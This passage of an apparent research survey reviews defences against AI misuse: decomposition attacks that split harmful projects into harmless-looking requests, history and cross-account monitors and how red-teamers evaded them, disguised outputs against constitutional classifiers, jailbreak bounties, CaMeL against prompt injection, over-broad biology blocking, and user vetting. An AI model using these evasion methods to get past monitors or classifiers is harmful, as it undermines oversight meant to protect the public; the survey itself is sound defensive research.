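In about a quarter of the sets, a change of wording seemed to decide whether the answer was safe. Some of this variation may be chance, because many of the models ran at settings where the same prompt can produce different answers. The grading model is also less reliable on dual-use answers than elsewhere. Its harm ratings for them differed from people's by an average of 0.78 on a 0-to-3 scale, while people's ratings differed from one another by 0.56.

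Uppaal and colleagues also examined whether the models had missed the risk. After a model gave an unsafe answer, they showed it the request again and asked whether it should answer fully, answer with limits or refuse. Some models usually chose a full answer, so they had misjudged the request. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though they had given an unsafe answer the first time. Better inference of intent would help with the first kind of failure but not with the second, which resembles that of the browsing assistants that recognised injections and followed them anyway.

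The purpose of each benign or malicious version in the benchmark is clear from its text, and a model scores well if it helps fully with the benign version. A malicious user could send that version too. A high score therefore shows that a model responds appropriately to a request's apparent purpose, but not that it can detect a false one.

Some answers depended less on correctly inferring the user's purpose. When models answered a dual-use request in general terms, 58% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. When they reframed the request as a safer task and gave concrete help with that, 19% were unsafe. The models may have reframed mainly the easier requests, so the figures do not prove that reframing caused the improvement. But a model that reframes a request may not need to work out who is asking. If asked how to defeat a lock, it can give a householder and a burglar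 the same advice on choosing a stronger one.

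## Harmful projects divided into harmless requests

Some harmful projects contain no single request that a detector could reasonably flag. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as many honest applicants do. A structural detector would find nothing unusual in the form of these requests. An intent-based detector that reads one message at a time would correctly classify a message as a request for a cover letter. To detect the fraud, a system would have to analyze the requests together, and even then they might contain no sign that the identity was false.

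### How much a divided task helps an attacker

Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker has two models. The strong one could complete a harmful task but refuses to. The weak one is an open-weight model without safeguards, which will attempt the task but lacks the knowledge to complete it. The attacker asks the strong model smaller questions that look harmless and has the weak model combine the answers. The defender runs the strong model and tries to detect the harmful project from the questions the model receives.

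They call the attacker's gain misuse uplift:

uplift = r_attack − r_weak

Here r_attack is the share of harmful tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone. If r_attack is 50% and r_weak is 30%, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

Measuring uplift requires tasks that are too hard for the weak model and that the strong model refuses to do. Existing collections rarely met both conditions, so Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice biology questions into more dangerous ones, then filtered the results.

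| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 wrote the candidates | 4,800 |
| Several strong models willing to answer agreed on the answer | 4,042 |
| A safety-trained Claude model refused | 1,227 |
| Weak models answered wrongly in at least four of five runs | 50 |

An appendix gives a higher total of 7,500 candidates, written in three rounds. Agreement between models took the place of an expert's check, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

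The next table shows the share of the 50 questions that an attacker answered correctly with the help of four commercial models.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Divided into smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Dividing the questions made the most difference with the models that refused most often. For GPT-5, the score rose from 1.3% to 50.6%, but this overstates the uplift because the low figure reflects refusals. Random guessing among four answers would score 25%, and the weak model scored 28% to 33% when it divided the questions and answered the parts itself. Compared with the weak model alone, GPT-5 added about 20 percentage points. GPT-5 also refused about half of the smaller questions, so many of them evidently still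 looked harmful.

An attacker gains less when their own model is better. When Brown and colleagues replaced the weak model with each of four larger open-weight models, GPT-5 added between 0 and 37 points. The largest gain was for a model that had itself refused many of the questions. The tests also used multiple-choice questions, which are much easier to complete than a real project.

### Reading one request or a whole history

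Brown and colleagues tested whether Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier, could recognise the divided questions one at a time. They made the harmless examples by dividing questions on similar subjects that commercial models normally answer. They then trained the classifier on a fifth of the examples and tested it again. The table gives the AUROC.

| Classifier | Jailbreaks | Divided questions |
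|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| After training | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Even after training on questions made by the same attack, the classifier did only slightly better on divided questions than the untrained version did on jailbreaks.

The next monitors examine a user's history. The simplest reads only the most recent requests. It worked when about half of them were harmful but failed when the user sent many ordinary requests in between, because the suspicious ones were no longer among the most recent. A second monitor scores every request and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious, however old they are. A language model then reads these together and decides whether to flag the user. The AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the reader, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama 3 70B.

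When Brown and colleagues set the second monitor to catch 90% of harmful users, 81% to 87% of its alarms were still false, depending on how rare the harmful requests were. (They call these figures false-positive rates, but each is the share of alarms that were false.) Without the history, the share ranged from 84% to nearly 100%.

Giving a monitor the full history does not necessarily help it catch more attacks than judging each session separately. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) tested monitors on 26 attacks that were spread over several sessions and rewritten to look less suspicious. A model that read the full history caught 13, one that judged each session separately caught 14, and one that read a selection of the most unusual messages caught 19. The paper attributes the better result to fragments that the rewriting could not remove. With only 26 attacks, these differences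 are uncertain, but they fit the finding that a monitor has to be selective about what it remembers.

### Judging the likely goal

Many history monitors ask a language model what a series of requests is for. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested this approach in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using simulated conversations in which an AI agent worked through 582 divided harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones. A monitor that judged the intent of all the requests together had an AUROC of 0.96, but one that read only the agent's latest message still reached 0.90. Many of the harmful tasks must therefore have included a step that looked suspicious by itself, so these tasks were easier to detect than the questions in Brown and colleagues' benchmark.

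Pramod and colleagues also measured when each monitor raised its first alarm. They defined a window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless conversations, the intent monitor flagged 96% of the harmful tasks, but its first alarm fell inside the window for at most 17%. Most of the other first alarms came before the window opened, often by just one message. An early alarm can prevent harm, but it rests on weaker evidence against the user.

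In another test, the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations. The alarms had some basis, since the users had asked for something harmful, but an operator would have been investigating people the agent had already refused.

A user's earlier messages can also make a detector less likely to flag a harmless request. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares a detector that reads each message alone with one that also reads the user's earlier messages. On one set of conversations, including the earlier messages reduced the false-positive rate from 51% to 22% and the false-negative rate from 6.3% to 4.2%. An ambiguous question may look less suspicious after several that suggest an ordinary purpose.

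In *TRACE* (2026), the model considers a harmless and a hostile reading of the conversation before each answer, then decides whether to answer normally, answer cautiously or decline. Jailbreaks spread over several messages succeeded 14.5% of the time, compared with 31.4% for the best competing defence and 74.9% with no defence. However, these conversations led towards an answer that the model should refuse, which a divided project may never include.

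### Following the path of a conversation

A monitor can also ignore what the user seems to want and measure how the conversation moves. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, convert each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar wording or meaning are close together. The conversation becomes a path from one point to the next. They then calculate features of its shape, including

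path length = Σ ‖vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ‖

directness = ‖v_N − v₁‖ / path length

where vᵢ is the position of message i and N is the number of messages. Suppose three messages are at (0, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 8). The path is 10 units long and ends 10 units from its start, so its directness is 1. If the third message returned to (0, 0), the path would be just as long but its directness would be 0.

Ozmen and Majumdar generated 7,525 attacks with a single method that moves gradually towards a forbidden request. They trained simple classifiers to predict which attacks would succeed from the path each one took. In the table, a turn is one user message and the reply.

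| Part of the conversation used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All of it, whatever its length | 0.99 |
| First six turns of conversations that lasted at least six | 0.65–0.70 |
| First two turns of the same conversations | 0.61 |

The first result came almost entirely from differences in conversation length. Successful attacks stopped after an average of 3.3 turns, while every failed attack continued to the eight-turn limit. When Ozmen and Majumdar made the lengths equal, a weak signal remained, and some of it was present after two turns.

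Ozmen and Majumdar describe this signal as a fingerprint of adversarial conversations, but their data contained no harmless conversations. The experiment shows that the path gives some indication of whether an attack will work, but it did not test whether the path can distinguish attackers from other users. A student who starts with a general question about chemistry and asks for more detail each time might follow a similar path. The method also needs an ordered conversation, and someone with a divided project can ask the questions in separate sessions.

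### Counting what a user has obtained

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) propose tracking what the model has given each user. They argue that a user can easily restate the purpose of a request, but can't so easily disguise what the model produces. Experts list the components of each harmful project in advance. A language model marks which of these components appear in the output of each session, and the monitor combines the marks into one inventory per user.

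Suppose the experts list four components of the job fraud: a CV, a cover letter, interview answers and a reference from a former employer. One session produces only the CV and is recorded as (1, 0, 0, 0). Two later sessions are recorded as (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0). The inventory has a 1 wherever any session has a 1, which gives (1, 1, 1, 0), or three of the four components. If the threshold is three quarters, the monitor flags the user, although an honest applicant could easily reach the same total.

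Isak and Dressman tested the method on 336 cases, in which the attacks involved two kinds of harmful project. It caught 75% of the attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately, and about 95% of its alarms were correct. A monitor that read a user's 20 most suspicious messages caught 72%, so most of the improvement came from using the user's history at all. The harmless cases combined ordinary ChatGPT conversations with failed attacks. Probably few of the ordinary users had an innocent reason to collect the same components, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms among people who do.

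This approach is closer to content-based detection than to a judgement of intent, although it applies to a collection of outputs rather than one text. It can't recognise a project that the experts haven't listed. The inventory also never shrinks, so a long-term customer can only move closer to the threshold.

### Attackers with several accounts

A monitor that keeps a separate history for each user can miss a project spread over several accounts, as the per-account detector for image attacks did. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their history monitor, but point out that opening accounts takes time and money, stricter identity checks would increase both, and frequently switching accounts may itself look suspicious.

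*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a later study also led by Davis Brown, removes the need to link accounts. Its method gives every request a suspicion score, then groups it with similar requests from all users. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they form an attack. The method therefore combines structural grouping with a final judgement about whether the requests share a goal.

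The test of the monitor used cybersecurity exercises that an automated attacker had divided between accounts. These were hidden among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any part of it.

| Harmless conversations per hostile one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
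| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Pooling the accounts helped in both cases, but the monitor caught fewer attacks when the harmless traffic grew. A real service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each hostile one. Even in this test, a 1.5% refusal rate would affect about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations.

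Six people with full access to the monitor then attacked it for two months. They found ways to scatter related requests among neighbouring groups, which delayed the final check. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor in response, but they say it does not solve the problem, because an attacker who puts enough effort into disguising requests can still complete part of a task.

### The cost to privacy

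These history monitors all need some record of what people have asked or received. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor a surveillance mechanism. Pooling accounts extends the surveillance, because the operator compares each person's requests with strangers' requests.

Commercial customers have objected to the storage this requires. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it can't detect misuse spread over sessions and accounts if it checks each exchange and immediately deletes it. Companies including Microsoft restricted their use of the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, and Anthropic changed course within three months. It now offers eligible organisations a temporary option to use Fable 5.2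 internally without data retention, and plans to move them to a system that can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a different arrangement that OpenAI has tried, in which a system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined signal. Such arrangements reduce what the AI company can read, but they may make it harder to connect the parts of an attack spread over several customers. A customer's employees would still be under surveillance, no matter who held the records.

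### Innocent projects that look the same

The consequences of a false alarm can be serious. OpenAI says in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it may suspend accounts, investigate users further and, in egregious cases, notify the police. Under *Our commitment to community safety*, the company may refer a threat of violence to the police even when the user has not stated a target, a method or a time. This may catch a real threat that a stricter rule would miss, but the decision then depends more on inference.

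False alarms are most likely for people whose work requires the same components as a harmful project. For example, someone who trains office staff to recognise fraudulent emails may, like a fraudster, need a convincing email and a copy of the company's login page. A request history that included the training schedule could help a monitor that judges the likely goal, but not one that only counts components. If the trainer never mentioned the course, both monitors might fail to distinguish the trainer from a fraudster.

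## Judging the answer, limiting permissions and vetting users

An operator who cannot tell the trainer from the fraudster can still judge how much the model's answer would help a fraudster, limit what the model can do, or check who the customer is. These measures don't require the operator to recognise an attack by its form or to guess the sender's purpose from the prompt.

### Rewarding safe answers

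Developers have usually trained chatbots to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes a model depend too heavily on the user's apparent intent. They gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details, which have legitimate uses but could also help someone cause injury. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when it asked more directly how to do the dangerous thing.

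Yuan and colleagues propose safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. It then practises on many prompts and receives a reward for each answer:

r = h × s

Here h is the answer's helpfulness and s is its safety under a written policy, both between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. Suppose three possible answers to a dual-use request receive these scores:

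| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and where to find qualified help | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The model learns to give the third answer without having to infer the user's intent. If the details were harmless, the full answer would have an s of 1 and earn 0.9, so the model would learn to give that instead. Uppaal and colleagues later based their utility score on the same product. Training penalizes minor violations less than serious ones, which pushes the model to make its mistakes less harmful.

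OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. Its models now judge whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than whether the prompt seeks advice or instructions for wrongdoing. A model may therefore outline well-known methods of car theft for anyone who asks. But if a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even information the policy would otherwise allow. Applying this rule requires little inference about intent, but an attacker can avoid it by not mentioning the plan.

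Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. They trained two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and was about as safe as the other model on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by more than one point on a 1-to-4 scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2.

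GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. These models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the training method. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also compared both pairs on 2,000 prompts related to wrongdoing:

| Models compared | Answers rated safe | More helpful answer |
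|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons of helpfulness were ties. GPT-5's failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grading model judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

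The study used a fixed sample of prompts, so it does not show how the method performs against an adaptive attacker. Deciding whether an answer is safe can also be difficult, and Uppaal and colleagues found that general answers to dual-use requests were often unsafe. The method does not address harmful projects split across several requests, where each answer may be harmless by itself.

Honest experts also lose access to some information. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the version of the request that o3 had answered, it withheld the figures and advised anyone doing licensed work to consult the manufacturer, so a professional would get the same answer as someone planning an attack.

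### Checking the exchange against written rules

An operator can also use a separate classifier to judge what the model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic around a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, the rules on chemical weapons permit explanations of school chemistry but restrict help with purifying controlled chemicals. A language model without safety training writes sample prompts and answers for each category. Other programs then translate, paraphrase and disguise these samples to create more training data.

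The system has two classifiers trained on this material. One reads the prompt, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. Both classify mainly by content, although the prompt classifier also learns to block a structural feature, an attempt to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable to the other classifier.

Anthropic paid people to attack a prototype, a practice known as red-teaming. Participants mainly sought a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the harmful questions in a field, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a successful one. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submitted method produced answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unprotected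 model's answers. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a real service.

A later version reduced the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%, and raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations. But its rules covered only chemical weapons, and the paid attackers had not targeted it. Under the prototype's broader rules, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.7%.

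*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the original design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through a long, harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer to look innocent to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. These methods made the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32%, but another lowered it only to 49%, so an attacker might find a disguise that weakens the model less.

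Their solution judges the answer together with the prompt. To save computation, the final version first applies a linear probe to the model's activations on every exchange. It sends the most suspicious 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier and combines the two scores. The table compares four designs. A "serious vulnerability" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight harmful questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

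| Design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by red-teamers | Real traffic refused | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

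Anthropic measured the last refusal rate, 0.05%, by running the system silently on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. That is one exchange in 2,000, and some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attacks. The rate is far below the false-positive rates of most of the prompt-injection detectors, although this system's rules cover a much narrower subject.

The evidence that the newer designs are harder to break is weaker. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed about four serious vulnerabilities. If the last design were no better, that many attempts would still reveal one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The designs also protected different models. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the last design in 1,736 hours, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with great effort and automated tools.

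A classifier of this kind has to recognise harmful material in whatever form the model writes it. One proof shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient output filter can do this in some settings. The classifier also needs rules that define in advance what is harmful. These rules are easier to write for nerve agents than for computer security, where a defender and an intruder may need the same answer.

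### The cost of broader rules

Anthropic faced this problem when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that covered cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it, which inconveniences an innocent user less than a refusal would. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also reports that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

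Within days, Anthropic suspended access because of US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak technique had prompted the controls. When Fable 5 returned at the start of July, it had a new classifier that blocked this technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers one known attack and is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

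The biology classifier was even broader. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch because harmful and beneficial research can involve the same work. For example, the scientists who developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, began by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic expected many false alarms but preferred them to delaying the model for everyone.

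In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could then answer ordinary questions about symptoms and laboratory results, but it still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology.

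Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's. If so, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. But these percentages compare one version with another and do not measure the share of harmless requests that the classifiers still block. A toxicologist whose work resembles a poisoner's would gain little from more precise rules, because the policy restricts the subject itself.

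### Limiting what injected text can do

Judging the answer protects less against prompt injection, because the harm often comes from an action the assistant takes. An email that reads "Here is the guest list" is harmless unless the assistant sends it to a stranger. An operator can instead design the assistant so that outside text cannot determine which actions it takes.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, built a system called CaMeL on this principle. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the budget to the colleague who requested it in this morning's email. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

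1. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: open the email, find the colleague's address, fetch the budget and send it.
2. A second language model reads the email and extracts the address. It has no access to tools, so it cannot send or delete anything.
3. An ordinary program, called an interpreter, runs the steps and labels each piece of data with its source and the people allowed to see it.
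4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against written security policies. It can block the action or ask the user to approve it.

If the email also contains an instruction to send the guest list to a stranger, the plan doesn't change, because the first model never reads the email. The attacker might still get the second model to return the wrong address. But the interpreter would record that the address came from an untrusted email, and a policy could block sending the budget to anyone without permission to read it.

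The guarantee, which MELON lacks, doesn't depend on recognising the injection. It holds even against an attacker who knows the whole design and can write any text, provided that the interpreter works correctly and the policies are right.

The main drawback is that the assistant becomes less flexible. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's office tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant. ProtectAI's detector and PIGuard caused a much larger drop in Nasr and colleagues' tests, although the two studies used different set-ups. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary assistant.

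Some tasks conflict with CaMeL's design. If a user asks an assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email, the plan depends on the email, which CaMeL's first model cannot read. The system could ask the user to approve each step, but people who see too many such requests tend to approve them without reading them.

CaMeL also leaves an attacker some influence over what the user reads. If someone asks for a summary of a product review, an injection could make the second model report that the product is excellent. The assistant would take no forbidden action, but the summary would be false. Someone has to write the security policies, and a policy that lets an assistant send any file to any address would protect very little. Jailbreaks are outside CaMeL's scope because it treats the user as trusted.

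### Checking the person

An operator can reasonably trust a user whose identity it has checked. It can use documents and registers to find out whether a hired tester has permission to attack a system, since it cannot determine this from the tester's queries.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company sells the same underlying model under two sets of rules. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. On many tasks the difference is small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes such gaps to Fable's safeguards. The difference would be much larger for a biologist whose main task is one that Fable blocks.

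For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access, which also apply to some of the company's other models:

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised attempts to break into systems, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
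| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 |

An individual must show government photo ID and describe the work, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two days. A company's own red team must provide stronger evidence, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance.

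OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on the premise that access should increase with trust, validation and safeguards (OpenAI, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). The programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added levels for people who provide more proof that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

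Vetting gives an operator evidence an attacker can't create by rewording a prompt. Anyone can type "I am a penetration tester", but forging a company's accreditation is harder and leaves more evidence. Lying is also riskier for a user who has handed over a passport.

The checks still establish who someone is and what they do for a living, but not why they are sending a particular request. An approved tester could attack a system without permission, and although Anthropic requires each test to be authorised, it relies on the organisation itself to confirm this. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its vetted business customers, acknowledges that the measures are not expected to prevent all misuse. Both companies therefore keep other safeguards. By default, Anthropic retains the data of everyone in its programme to monitor for misuse, and at every level it prohibits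 requests with stated malicious intent.

Criminals may also steal an approved account, which is worth more to them than an ordinary one. Since September 2026, individual members of OpenAI's programme have had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey to keep their access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic requires multi-factor sign-in at its lowest level, and background checks and company-controlled devices at the higher levels.

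Some honest people will fail the checks because they lack the required credentials. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team level only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. A student teaching herself the same skills can apply only for the lowest level, which does not cover developing exploits. Vetting can also exclude people who do not want to give an AI company their identity documents.

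Vetting is most practical for a small group of professionals who regularly use a restricted ability. It would be far less practical for the 1,000 people who ask about the lethal dose of a common medicine. Few of them would upload a passport to get an answer, and a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets should not have to.

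## Two proofs about the limits of detection

Most of the detectors tested against adaptive attackers failed, but experiments cannot rule out that someone will build a better one. Two theorems concern what any detector can achieve. Tramèr's theorem shows that detecting altered images reliably is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. A theorem by Ball and colleagues shows that, for some language models, a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot pick out certain hostile prompts.

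### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection has only a limited advantage over classification, even though a detector can reject a suspicious image without working out what it shows.

The proof compares the robust risk of a classifier with that of a detector, which here means a classifier that can also reject images. A classifier's robust risk at distance ε is the share of images for which an attacker can cause a wrong label by changing the image by at most ε. A detector's robust risk is the share of images for which it fails to label the original correctly, or accepts and mislabels some altered image within ε. Rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error, so a detector cannot score well by rejecting everything.

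The theorem states that if a detector has robust risk β at distance ε, someone can build from it a classifier, with no option to reject, whose robust risk at distance ε/2 is at most β. The classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the image. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier uses the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label.
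3. If there is no such image, it picks a label at random.

Take an original image x on which the detector is robust, and an altered image x̂ that the attacker has moved by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search in step 2 always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may instead find some other image, x′. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between two points is never more than the distance by way of a third, so

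d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector accepts x′, which is within ε of x, so it must give x′ the correct label. The new classifier is therefore right on every image where the detector was robust.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. A receiver can detect one or two flipped digits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearest valid message, so 001 becomes 000. In Tramèr's proof, the original image corresponds to the valid message and the attacker's changes to the flipped digits.

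The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any image that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. Unlike the first construction, it may reject many ordinary images, because it accepts and correctly labels an unaltered image only if the classifier would have withstood an attack on it.

### Checking published claims

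The theorem gives a quick test of whether a claim about a detector is plausible. Tramèr's example is a hypothetical CIFAR-10 detector with 90% robust accuracy when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels. Such a detector implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4 levels. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%, after years of work by many researchers. The detector's designers would therefore be claiming, perhaps without realising it, a large advance in robust classification.

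Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Many of the papers reported only false-positive and false-negative rates, which give a lower limit on the accuracy they claimed:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + false-negative rate + ordinary error rate)

For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had a false-positive rate of 20%, a false-negative rate of 19% and an ordinary error rate of 5% against attacks with a distortion of up to 4. Its robust accuracy was therefore at least 56%. This implies that a classifier could be just as accurate at a distortion of 2, where the best known classifier had an accuracy of 10%.

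Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known. The table shows four of them.

| Dataset | Attack limit for the detector | Accuracy implied at half the limit | Best classifier known in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Distortion of 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distortion of 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distortion of 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| ImageNet | 26 of 255 levels per colour value | 7% | 5% |

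The last gap is small, so not all 12 results were equally suspicious. But none of the papers mentioned that its results implied progress in classification.

The most likely explanation is weak testing. Most designers had tested only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of performance against the worst possible attack. Some adaptive tests were also too weak. One MNIST detector appeared to withstand distortions of up to 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed that much distortion could usually replace a 3 with a real 8, and no detector could recover the original label. Other researchers, including Carlini and Wagner, broke many of the 14 detectors.

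Results on the two tasks matched the theorem's prediction almost exactly for defences with mathematical guarantees, where weak testing cannot inflate the results. The best guaranteed classifier reached 39% at 4 of 255 levels, and the best guaranteed detector reached 37% at 8 of 255.

### When the reduction does not apply

The classifier in the proof is impractical because step 2 has to search every image within a given distance for one that the detector accepts, and nobody knows how to do this reliably for a neural network. A detector could therefore be as good as its designers say without giving anyone a usable classifier.

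Tramèr argues that such a detector would still be surprising. The classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and a shortage of data seems to limit robustness more than a shortage of computation. On CIFAR-10, for example, classifiers trained on attacked images can already label all the attacked training images correctly, but still fail on new ones. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether much more computation would help, so the theorem gives a reason to doubt a detector but does not prove that it fails.

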